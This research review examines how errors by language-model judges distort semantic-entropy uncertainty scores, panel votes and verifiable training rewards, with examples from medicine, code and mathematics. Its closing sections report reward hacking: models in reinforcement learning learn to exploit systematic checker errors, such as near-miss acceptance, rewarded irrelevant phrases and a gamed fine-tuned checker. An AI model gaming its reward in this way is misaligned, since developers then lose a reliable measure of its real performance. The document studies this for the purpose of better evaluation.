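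Ielanskyi and colleagues propose calculating the AUROC separately with several graders and prompts, then taking the mean. The standard deviation of the result reached 0.04 with one grader, and using four roughly halved it. Averaging reduces the influence of any single grader's biases, but it doesn't remove a bias they all share, such as marking wordy answers wrong. Tasks with exact checks, such as code that must pass a set of tests, avoid this problem because the grade doesn't depend on wording.

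### One model in both roles

Language model graders can also share a bias with the uncertainty score. Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same model grades the answers and helps produce the score, its errors will probably correlate with the score and inflate the AUROC. They expect the effect to be small because such errors are fairly rare.

This could happen with semantic entropy, which uses a judge to group sampled answers by meaning. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, with ten samples for each. It gets 50 right, and the samples for each of these all mean the same thing. It gets the other 50 wrong, and the samples for each of these are split evenly between the right answer and a wrong one. For ten of the 50 it gets wrong, the judge can't distinguish the two answers, as might happen with "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D", so it merges them and the entropy is zero. If a perfect grader marks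 the answers, the AUROC is 0.90, which correctly reflects the ten undetected mistakes.

If the same judge also grades the answers, it compares "KRAS G12D" with the reference "KRAS G12C", a pair it has already treated as equivalent, and marks the answer correct. Now 60 answers have a passing grade and zero entropy, and 40 have a failing grade and high entropy. The AUROC is 1, although users would still receive no warning about ten wrong answers. False splits also inflate the AUROC. A judge that treats "The City of Light" and "Paris" as different answers raises the entropy of a right answer and then marks it wrong.

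The effect depends on how often the judge makes such errors. If it merged the answers on only one of the 50 wrong questions, the AUROC would be 0.99 with a perfect grader and 1 with the shared judge. This supports Santilli and colleagues' view that the inflation is usually small, but the inflation could matter on topics where the judge often confuses the same names.

No 2026 study appears to have isolated this effect. Ilia and Aziz come closest, because Llama 3.1 8B was both one of their answering models and one of their graders. When it graded its own answers to trivia questions, the wrong answers it marked correct tended to be ones it had given a high probability per token. This pattern would inflate the AUROC of per-token probability as an uncertainty score. But the observation rests on a few errors among 100 answers. It also doesn't test a shared judge of equivalence, because a separate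 NLI classifier grouped the samples for semantic entropy. Valjakka and colleagues marked the cases in which a model graded its own answers, and their main conclusions don't rely on those cases.

Trained detectors can also acquire a shared bias from their labels. A probe learns from graded answers, and if the same grader supplies the test labels, the probe scores higher for reproducing the grader's mistakes. Hoche and colleagues avoided this by using Qwen2.5-32B to label their training data and Llama 3.1 70B to label their test data. Farquhar and colleagues likewise used different models for grouping and grading, though both came from OpenAI. A second model won't repeat mistakes peculiar to the first, but both may still be wrong about the same facts.

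A direct test would need two judges and a set of human labels. Each judge would group the answers and grade them, and the test would compute an AUROC for each pairing of one judge's groupings with one judge's grades. If using one model in both roles inflates the result, the AUROC should exceed the value based on human labels by more when the same model groups and grades than when different models do.

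## When the judge makes the same mistakes as the model it measures

Two different models can still make the same mistakes. Shared errors are harder to find than other judge errors because researchers usually look for errors where two models disagree.

### A repeated mistake and a missed distinction

Suppose a researcher asks a model ten times for the medical term for difficulty swallowing. The right answer is "dysphagia". "Dysphasia", which differs by one letter, is an impairment of language.

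If the model answers "dysphasia" every time, even a perfect equivalence judge puts all the answers in one group, so semantic entropy is zero.

If the model gives each term five times and the judge treats them as spellings of one term, semantic entropy is also zero. The judge's mistake then keeps the score from showing that the model is guessing.

A researcher who suspects that a judge has wrongly treated two terms as equivalent might check the verdict with several other judge models. If those models also fail to distinguish the terms, their agreement makes a measurement error look like a confirmed result.

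Current models can probably tell these two terms apart, but medicine has thousands of rarer ones. A missed distinction does the most harm when the measured model's answers vary between the same terms. This overlap is plausible because a model that has not learned how two terms differ may mix them up when it answers and merge them when it judges. Suppose a judge merges 5% of all pairs of related terms but 40% of the pairs that the measured model mixes up. A validation study on randomly chosen pairs would give a specificity of about 0.95, but the specificity would be only 0.60 on the pairs that determine the entropy.

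Different models lack much of the same knowledge. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan et al., 2026) tested five open models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, in Arabic and English. A fact counted as unknown to a model if fewer than a quarter of the model's valid samples were right, and 67–93% of the facts were unknown, depending on the model. For pairs of models from different families, the facts unknown to both made up 75–91% of those unknown to at least one. Most of this overlap is inevitable when so many facts are unknown, and it was only 1.1 to 1.6 times what it would be if the models' gaps were independent.

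This is indirect evidence about equivalence judges, because judging whether two answers match requires less knowledge than answering the question. A judge can classify Cairo and Nairobi as different cities even if it can't identify the right answer.

More samples cannot restore a distinction that the judge never makes. Suppose a judge separates meaning A from meanings B and C but always merges B with C. A model that gives A and B half the time each produces the same verdicts as a model that gives A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, even though their true entropies are 0.693 and 1.040.

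A judge that only partly distinguishes meanings also makes semantic entropy harder to estimate, even when the researcher knows the judge's exact error rates. In *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) analysed a judge that is only slightly better than chance at telling three meanings apart. If its error rates are the same for all meanings, the lowest achievable worst-case squared error in the entropy estimate shrinks in proportion to n^(−3/2), where n is the number of answers. If the false merge rate depends on which meanings the judge compares, the error generally shrinks more slowly, in proportion to n^(−4/3). With sixteen times as many answers, the error would fall to 1/64 of its original size in the first case and about 1/40 in the second. The result concerns large samples and weak judges, so it gives little guidance for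 ten answers and a good judge.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared errors by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. It covered 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the Helm leaderboard. Each question had three wrong options, so random mistakes would match a third of the time, but the models' mistakes matched 60% of the time on average. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random mistakes.

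More accurate models shared more mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' regression for Helm, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average choose the same wrong answer about 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models do. A shared developer adds only 2 points. On the other leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy adds 5 points, a shared developer adds 7 and a shared architecture adds 8.

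The researchers also graded models using the answers of another model, the judge, as the key. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, particularly those from the same company, and lowered the scores of more accurate models. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and the judge gets those 60 and 20 others right. Both are wrong on the remaining 20. If they choose the same wrong answer on 12 of these, the model's measured accuracy is 72% instead of 60%. A judge that follows a correct reference avoids this problem, but the experiment with swapped references showed that some judges override a reference that conflicts with their own answer.

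Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure of similarity that corrects for chance in the same way as Cohen's kappa:

κ_p = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the probability that two models choose the same option, based on the probabilities they give to each option and averaged over the questions. The agreement expected from independent models is c_exp = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(m − 1), where a and b are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right option, and m is the number of options. If a is 0.8, b is 0.7 and m is 4, c_exp is 0.58. If c_obs for these models is 0.75, their κ_p is 0.40.

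Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade 39 models' free-form answers to MMLU-Pro questions without reference answers. Judges gave higher grades to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy (partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the similarity between models from different developers rose with their accuracy.

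Models can agree on a wrong answer without sharing a defect, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an option close to the right answer may attract the more accurate models. In *ADAGE* (2026), a test of reasoning about proverbs, near matches accounted for 34.4% of models' errors in Arabic, and randomly chosen wrong options accounted for 26.9%. People are drawn to some of the same wrong answers as models. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) found that wrong options on reading tests that attracted more students also tended to attract more language models, but the correlation was only 0.315.

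Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty probably does not explain why similarity rises with capability. Tempting wrong answers could still explain it, since even an easy question can have one very attractive wrong option. The score is wrong whenever a judge accepts the model's mistake, whatever the cause. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy, because a judge trained on different data might avoid mistakes that come from shared training data but still accept a tempting wrong answer.

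### How many votes a panel is worth

Researchers often combine several judges by majority vote, hoping that their mistakes will cancel. To measure how independent the judges are, record each verdict as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let r be the average correlation between two judges' records. The panel's average error then varies as much as that of a smaller panel of independent judges, whose size is the number of *effective votes*:

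effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation r between judges is 0, n judges count as n independent votes, and if r is 1, they count as one. If nine judges count as two votes, r is about 0.44, since 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) is about 2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as only 1/r, or about 2.3 votes.

The example of nine judges comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The number of votes depends on the task. For entailment labels, the panel was worth 2.18 votes on 1,000 sentence pairs from MNLI, where the correlation was 0.39, and 2.35 votes on SNLI. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses, the correlation was 0.44 and the panel was worth 1.99 votes.

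On the entailment tasks, a judge is counted as wrong when it disagrees with the majority of 100 people. The pairs come from Nie and colleagues' collection, which favours contested cases, so some of these errors are defensible minority readings. But even on the 179 MNLI pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. On the full MNLI sample, ten human labels per pair were equivalent to 5.79 independent votes, which implies a correlation of only 0.08. This comparison is approximate because Kohli drew the ten labels at random for each pair instead of following the same ten people.

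The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the MNLI pairs, almost the same as the best single judge's 71.8%. A simulation of independent judges with the same error rates reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 pairs, about 29 of the labels were wrong. Prompting the judges to reason before they answered raised the correlation to 0.46.

On the pairs that all nine judges got wrong, about half of the wrong labels were "contradiction", although only 16.5% of the sampled pairs were contradictions. In a test of bidirectional entailment, wrongly labeling a pair a contradiction can cause a false split but not a false merge. Such a panel might therefore overstate a model's uncertainty, whereas judges that miss a specialist distinction understate it.

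The number of effective votes does not measure how often a majority is right. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, estimated that its 21 judge configurations were worth 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel did better than any single judge. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that an average correlation also does not show where another vote would help, because it can change a decision only when the existing votes are close.

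Panels can also miss faults in the tests themselves. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examined 348 pairs from BLiMP, an English grammar test in which one sentence of each pair is supposed to be more acceptable. Native speakers rejected the intended label for 5.5% of the pairs, but a panel of language models flagged only 1.7%. When asked to choose between the two sentences, models found 9–20% of the faulty labels across BLiMP and a similar test in Quebec French, while a single person found about 47%. The models agreed with the intended labels on most pairs, so they would have looked accurate if judged by raw agreement.

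### Whether judges from different companies help

Researchers may choose judges from different companies or model families to make the judges' errors less alike, but studies disagree about how well this works. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges that choose the better of two responses. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using the models' written answers and probes of their internal states. The table gives the average correlation between two judges' errors.

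| Study | What the judges decided | Same family or company | Different families or companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SynthAVE* | Product labels | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, one type of probe | Whether a claim is true | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Kohli | Entailment on MNLI | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier models | The better response | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Differences in capability explain part of the disagreement. Hossain and colleagues' main panel used five small open models with two prompts each, making ten judges. Their correlation was 0.21, so they counted as about 3.5 independent votes. The frontier models GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91–93% on RewardBench, but their correlation was 0.56. Although they came from different companies, the three counted as only about 1.4 independent votes. Similarly, the highest correlation in Kohli's panel,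 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Pairing a frontier model with a small open model lowered the correlation between their errors to 0.07. Part of this drop is due to the difference in their error rates. If one judge is wrong on 11% of items and another on 34%, close to the averages here, the correlation cannot exceed 0.49. The measured value is still far below this limit.

Greater independence did not always make the majority vote more accurate. On RewardBench, a mixed panel of six frontier and five open models was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes. Its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences between responses where the frontier models were much less accurate, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3%.

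Ignoring the correlation can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference, but a test that counted each item once did not.

Gorbett and colleagues explain why a less correlated judge may still accept the same false claims. They call the share of false claims that two judges both accept *false agreement*. If the judges accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and the correlation between these errors is r, then:

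false agreement = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two judges each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. They will both accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Replacing one with a judge from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26, but if the new judge accepts 25% of false claims, both judges will still accept the same 9.5%. In the study, the rate of false agreement on one type of probe was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. On another type, it was 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them, even though the correlation was lower across families (0.35, compared with 0.42 within them).

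Using a judge from a different model family can therefore help, but the benefit depends on how accurate the new judge is and how capable the models are. The kind of decision the judge makes may also matter, since each study used a different task.

Researchers can find some shared errors without human labels. Gorbett and colleagues showed models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both models accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent and the check misses their shared error. It would probably also miss the error if two equivalence judges consistently treated "dysphagia" and "dysphasia" as the same term.

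A judge with a different design may also make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with decision models, which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. All the judges applied the same grading criteria to the same material. The language models' verdicts matched the decision model Jev's answer in 96.0% of cases on its most confident errors, compared with 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

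The judges also agreed with one another more than with human labels on all seven datasets with graded scales. Some of this could come from different grading conventions rather than from gaps in the judges' knowledge. In a dataset of learners' essays, 46.8% of the average human ratings fell halfway between two levels, and the researchers rounded them up. A judge that chose the lower level was therefore counted as wrong, even though that level was just as close to the human average.

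*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* describes a similar pattern in law. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had three senior law students and three language models assess GPT-5.4's reasoning about 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The models judged consistently, but their assessments aligned only weakly with the students'. The average scores did not show this difference. With the simplest prompt, for example, the students rated conciseness 3.87 out of 5 on average and the models rated it 3.83. The sample is small, and if the students disagreed among themselves, no judge could have matched all of them closely.

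### Evidence from medicine

Most of this research concerns whether an answer is correct, how good it is, or which of two responses is better, so it does not directly measure errors about equivalence. Kohli's entailment labels come closest, but they apply to ordinary sentences that require little specialist knowledge.

*Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations* (2026) tests equivalence in medicine more directly. It uses terms from ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, and NCIt, a vocabulary from the US National Cancer Institute. The researchers simulated annotators who disagreed by choosing either random terms or near misses, such as two concepts under the same heading or a concept and its broader category. They then checked how accurately each equivalence measure recovered the annotators' true level of agreement.

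Measures based on language models' probabilities, an NLI classifier and written verdicts from Qwen3.5 9B were the most stable when near misses replaced random terms. This is encouraging for short medical terms, but it is an average over many pairs, and judges with the same average error could fail on the same terms or on different ones.

Studies with medical experts show that judges can treat different meanings as equivalent or equivalent meanings as different. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) used DeepSeek V4 Pro to compare answers with references. The model's agreement with medical experts had a kappa of 0.649, and a senior physician's review of 74 disagreements suggested that language model judges relied too much on shared wording and often missed errors that depended on context. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini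 sometimes treated clinically equivalent terms as different. For example, it rejected a statement about acute rhinosinusitis that experts considered supported by evidence on closely related conditions.

Many validation studies could not detect a distinction that the judge misses, even if it missed it often. An annotator who does not know that two terms differ may, like the judge, wrongly accept them as equivalent. For *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, an author who is not a medical expert checked 200 of GPT-5-mini's verdicts and agreed with 96.5%. Testoni and Calixto likewise left more extensive expert evaluation of their medical answer groups to future work.

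Agreement among models does not show that a judge is correct. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), a small Qwen3 judge agreed with a larger Qwen3 model on 94.8% of 500 examples and with GPT-5 on 92.2%. The paper also compared the judges with expert labels on 125 examples, including 70 on which the judges were unanimous. Including unanimous examples is essential because checking only disagreements would miss any error that every judge shares.

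A direct test would need to find out whether a judge merges the same terms that the measured model mixes up. It could have these steps:

1. Choose pairs of related terms and pairs of synonyms from a medical vocabulary, and have at least two specialists label each pair for a stated question. *A Semi-Automated Annotation Workflow for Paediatric Histopathology Reports Using Small Language Models* (2026) provides a useful design. It classifies pairs of kidney biopsy phrases as exact, the same concept, similar enough or different, and tests the judge in both orders.
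2. Ask the measured model questions for which one term in each related pair is the answer. Sample ten answers to each question and record the pairs for which the model gives both terms.
3. Have the judge decide whether the terms in every pair mean the same, without telling it which is the right answer.
4. Compare the judge's false merge rate on pairs that the model mixed up with its rate on other pairs that are equally similar in spelling and equally common in text.
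5. Repeat the comparison with the measured model as its own judge, with judges from the same and other developers, and with people who have no medical training.

If the judge falsely merges the pairs that the model mixed up about as often as it merges other pairs, its average specificity is a reasonable guide to its effect on semantic entropy. A higher rate on the pairs that the model mixed up would be evidence of shared error. Shared training is a more likely cause if only the models merge those pairs, but if untrained people merge them too, the terms are probably confusing.

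Recalculating semantic entropy with the specialists' labels would then show how many wrong answers the shared errors had hidden. The test would need about 435 pairs in each group to detect a rise in the false merge rate from 5% to 10% with 80% power at the 5% significance level. Medical vocabularies are large enough, but a strong model may mix up too few terms to fill one of the groups. The researchers would then have to use rarer terms or combine several models.

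## Measured judge errors in code and mathematics, and their effect on training

Testing a judge on medical terms requires specialists, but in programming and mathematics a computer can often decide whether two outputs are equivalent. Researchers can therefore count a judge's errors on thousands of outputs without relying on another language model. Developers in these fields also use judges' verdicts as training rewards, so researchers can see how the errors affect the models trained on them.

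### What running a program can establish

Two programs are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every valid input. For example, one program might find the largest number in a list by sorting the list, and another by checking each number in turn. Their code is different, but they return the same number for any given list.

Running two programs on test inputs can prove that they differ, but not that they are equivalent. Suppose a program meant to find the largest number in a list starts with zero as its largest number so far and replaces it whenever it meets a larger one. It passes every test with a positive number in the list, but returns zero for a list of negative numbers. No general method can decide equivalence for every pair of programs, and real test suites have many gaps. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards.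 In one of them, running 80 times as many tests on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, lowered models' measured success rates by up to 19–29%.

Checking a judge with tests gives a minimum count of its false merges, because more tests might expose more differences. It gives a maximum count of its false splits, because some programs that passed the same tests may still differ.

### A judge that groups programs

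In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) adapted semantic entropy to code. They tested five models from OpenAI and Google on 1,711 problems in Python, Java and SQL. For each problem, a model wrote one program by always choosing the most likely token, then ten more at a temperature of 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether two programs would give the same outputs for all valid inputs. The researchers grouped the programs as in ordinary semantic entropy and used the entropy of the groups to predict whether the first program was correct.

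The usual NLI classifier put all eleven programs in one group on more than 80% of the Python and SQL problems, so the entropy was zero whether the code was right or wrong. Its AUROC on Python was close to chance (0.50–0.53) for four of the five models and 0.74 for the other. With Gemini as the judge, the AUROC was 0.83–0.86 on Python, 0.67–0.84 on SQL and 0.63–0.70 on Java.

The researchers looked for false merges by running the programs and counting the judge's groups whose members behaved differently from each other. They looked for false splits in Python by collecting all programs with identical outputs, finding the judge's group that contained most of them, and counting the rest as misplaced. For SQL they knew only whether each query had passed, so they treated all correct queries for a problem as equivalent. They ran these checks for the most and the least accurate of the five models.

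| Programs | Groups with a false merge | Equivalent programs split off |
|---|---|---|
| Python, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9% | 10.3% |
| Python, GPT-4o-mini | 3.9% | 17.9% |
| SQL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.3% | at most 45.1% |
| SQL, GPT-4o-mini | 6.9% | at most 42.4% |

The low rates of false merges are weaker evidence of accurate judging than they appear. If all eleven programs for a problem behave identically, even a judge that merges everything produces a group with no errors, so the rate depends on how often the model's programs agree. The SQL check is also weak, because it counts two queries that both fail as the same even if they return different data. The Python figures come from 444 problems and leave out cases where a program crashed. Including those cases raises the rates to 5.3% and 6.5%.

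The false split rates count misplaced programs, not pairs, so they can't be read as 1 minus sensitivity.

Bouchard and colleagues also tested whether the order of the programs matters. They reshuffled them ten times for 100 problems in each setting, and the AUROC typically varied by two to four percentage points. This variation is much smaller than the advantage over the NLI classifier, but large enough to reverse a close comparison between two methods.

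### Whether false splits are the safe error

Bouchard and colleagues call false splits conservative because they make the system overestimate its uncertainty. A simple split always raises the entropy, but the entropy can fall if the judge also puts the stray program in the wrong group. For example, if eleven programs form true groups of eight and three, and the judge moves one from the smaller group to the larger, the entropy falls from 0.59 to 0.47. This is probably uncommon, since the rates of false merges are low.

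Whether overestimating uncertainty is safe depends on how the estimate is used. If a system blocks every program above a fixed entropy, false splits cause needless blocks but do not let more bad code through. Suppose instead that a reviewer can check only the 20 most uncertain of 100 programs, and 20 of the 100 are wrong. With perfect grouping, all the wrong programs might have an entropy of 0.6 and all the correct ones zero, so the reviewer would catch every error. If false splits raise ten of the correct programs to 0.9, those ten take up half of the reviewer's checks, and ten wrong programs go unchecked.

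False splits are also likely to occur mainly on problems that the model gets right. All correct programs for a problem are equivalent, while incorrect ones often fail in different ways, so the judge has fewer equivalent pairs to split. False splits would then raise the uncertainty of correct code more than that of incorrect code and lower the AUROC.

The evidence that false splits do not harm error prediction is that the AUROC stayed high despite them. For GPT-4o-mini's programs, it was 0.86 on Python and 0.84 on SQL, although the measured split rate was more than twice as high on SQL. This makes severe damage unlikely, but it remains unproven that false splits do no harm, because the two languages differ in many other ways and nobody recalculated the scores with the splits repaired. For Python, the researchers could repair them by grouping the programs by their actual outputs. Changing the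 judge did matter somewhat, since the AUROC of functional entropy fell from 0.745 to 0.711 when GPT-4o-mini replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge of Gemini 2.5 Pro's SQL queries.

### Why mathematics checkers err in opposite directions

A mathematics checker compares a model's final answer with a reference. Rule-based checkers use string comparison and algebra, and model-based checkers ask a language model. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based checkers on answers to problems from four training datasets. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86% of the correct answers, and only 78% on the hardest dataset. These figures use GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard for correctness, and its agreement with people on 1,000 answers had a kappa of 0.93.

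The rules missed obvious matches, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes", or 0.5π and 90° in a geometry problem. They missed a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, partly because those models solved harder problems with more complicated answers. A rule-based checker may therefore understate the gap between a strong model and a weak one.

A checker's settings also affect how often it rejects correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that tested four configurations of widely used checkers on the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these answers. Gupta and Joshi also review a study in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct.

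Model-based checkers tend to err the other way. On the MATH-500 problem set, according to Gupta and Joshi, one study found these rates:

| Checker | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language model | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |

If a model got half of its answers right, the rule-based checker would report an accuracy of about 45% and the language model about 59%. The language model's error rates are far higher than those of the small answer matchers that Chandak and colleagues tested on MATH, so its rates apply to one model and prompt, not to every model-based checker. A reward model in another study erred mostly in the other direction, wrongly rejecting 39.2% of answers but wrongly accepting only 2.0%.

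The most likely explanation for the usual pattern is how each checker handles cases its developers did not foresee. A rule-based checker rejects any answer that no rule matches, including correct answers in an unforeseen form. A test suite accepts any program that passes its tests, even if the program has a fault they don't cover. A language model has no fixed default, but it may accept a wrong answer that resembles the reference if it doesn't work through the difference. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of the errors depends more on what a checker tests and who built it than on whether it uses rules or a model. For example, tests written by language models often reject correct programs.

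### Random errors weaken the learning signal

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* uses these checkers to train models. The model writes several answers to each question, and the checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. A common algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Training then makes answers with a positive result more likely and answers with a negative result less likely. If one of four answers is right, the right one gets 0.75 and the others get −0.25. (GRPO usually also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.)

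Suppose the checker's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. Let r be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then:

average reward = (1 − specificity) + J × r

Subtracting the group's average removes the constant term and leaves the correct signal multiplied by J. With a J of 0.5, the right answer in the example gets 0.375 on average and each wrong answer gets −0.125. Gaps in pairwise consistency scores shrink in the same way.

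*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) predicts that random errors slow learning but do not change where it ends if J is positive. The model should learn nothing if J is zero and get worse if J is negative. When the researchers added errors to the rewards for Python programs, the direction of learning matched these predictions, but the final scores differed. The model scored 20.8 with correct rewards. At a J of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were wrongful acceptances. Slower learning can therefore lead to a lower final score when the amount of training is fixed.

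J does not predict every result. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5 7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed (J = 0.2), slightly below the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were reversed (J = 0.4).

### Errors that training can exploit

A model can't learn anything from a judge's random errors, but it can learn from errors that the judge always makes on the same kind of answer. If the model can produce such answers, training makes them more common, and the judge's error rate rises. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of error in one experiment. Small models were trained on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always compute the right answer, with one type of error at a time added to the checker. The table gives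 the models' accuracy on 500 new sums.

| Checker used in training | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
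| Accepts any output with a certain irrelevant feature | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The checker that accepts near misses makes a kind of false merge. By about training step 50 of 500, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, because the models had learned to get close to the correct one. When all the answers in a group earn the same reward, each reward minus the group average is zero, and learning stops. An equivalence judge that merges two similar medical terms could have the same effect on a smaller scale, since a model that earns full reward for either term isn't trained to distinguish them.

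A checker's error rate before training does not show how much its errors will harm the trained model. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer instead of both, the checker made fewer errors at the start, but the models ended up less accurate, probably because the narrower rule pushed them to overestimate or underestimate.

The last row of the table also shows a case that the theory of random errors does not predict. This checker never rejected a right answer, so its sensitivity was 1 and its J could not fall below zero. Random errors with the same J would at worst have stopped the learning, yet the models became much less accurate than before training. The irrelevant feature tended to accompany bad solutions, so rewarding it also rewarded those solutions. Rewarding a different feature that accompanied mostly sound reasoning left the Qwen model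 at 64.3%.

Egashira and colleagues confirmed this pattern with 51 short phrases, training a separate model for each. Before training, they measured how much better or worse than average outputs were when they contained each phrase. Rewarding a common phrase associated with worse outputs led to collapse. Rewarding one associated with better outputs usually led to a plateau, and rare phrases associated with worse outputs tended to disappear without doing harm.

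Consistent false splits did much less damage, because a model can learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English, and the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese while still improving at arithmetic. But the false splits of real checkers can lower the final score. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which fixing a rule-based checker's wrongful rejections raised the score from 51.8 to 54.5.

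These errors were artificial and the task was simple, but Huang and colleagues observed a model exploiting a real checker. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics problems with a rule-based checker and a small language model that rechecked every answer the rules rejected. They then fine-tuned the small model to check answers better, which raised its sensitivity on these rejected answers from 0.49 to 0.62 and the share of its acceptances that were correct from 0.68 to 0.73.

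The fine-tuned checker was better than the original small model, but training with it gave a worse result. The best average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 55.6 with the fine-tuned checker, 57.3 with the original small model and 55.0 with the rules alone. After about 450 training steps, the reward from the fine-tuned checker rose sharply while the reward according to GPT-4o fell. GPT-4o could also have been wrong about the unusual answers that appeared late in training, but benchmark accuracy fell as well, which supports its judgments.

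A checker that gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning did not have this problem. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a model in training more ways to influence the verdict. The original small model was not exploited during training either, but it failed many of their separate tests that used deliberately misleading answers. A stronger model might have found those weaknesses. Some judges accept empty or generic responses as correct.

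Wrongful acceptances do not always lead to exploitation. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, incomplete tests for Python programs raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 training steps, so the model apparently never learned to exploit the gaps in the tests.

### Rewarding a model for different answers

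Training can also use an equivalence judge to reward a model for giving different answers. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model writes eight responses to a request, and a classifier groups those that mean the same. Each response's reward is its quality score multiplied by a diversity score, which is the share of the other seven responses that fall outside its group. A response grouped with two others gets a diversity score of 5/7. False splits are unsafe here because each one raises the reward for repeating an answer.

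Li and colleagues trained the classifier on the human labels collected for *NoveltyBench*, and it was right on 78% of 100 held-out pairs. They don't report how many of its errors were false splits. For mathematics, they trained another classifier to decide whether two solutions use the same strategy. It agreed with labels from another model, Llama 3.3 70B, on 89% of 200 pairs.

Training with the diversity reward raised Llama 3.3 70B's average number of distinct responses on *NoveltyBench* from 2.95 to 4.26 out of ten, while training for quality alone lowered it to 2.31. But the benchmark's classifier was trained on the same human labels as the reward classifier, so the two may share errors. A model that had learned to make the reward classifier count equivalent responses as distinct could therefore also score well on the benchmark.

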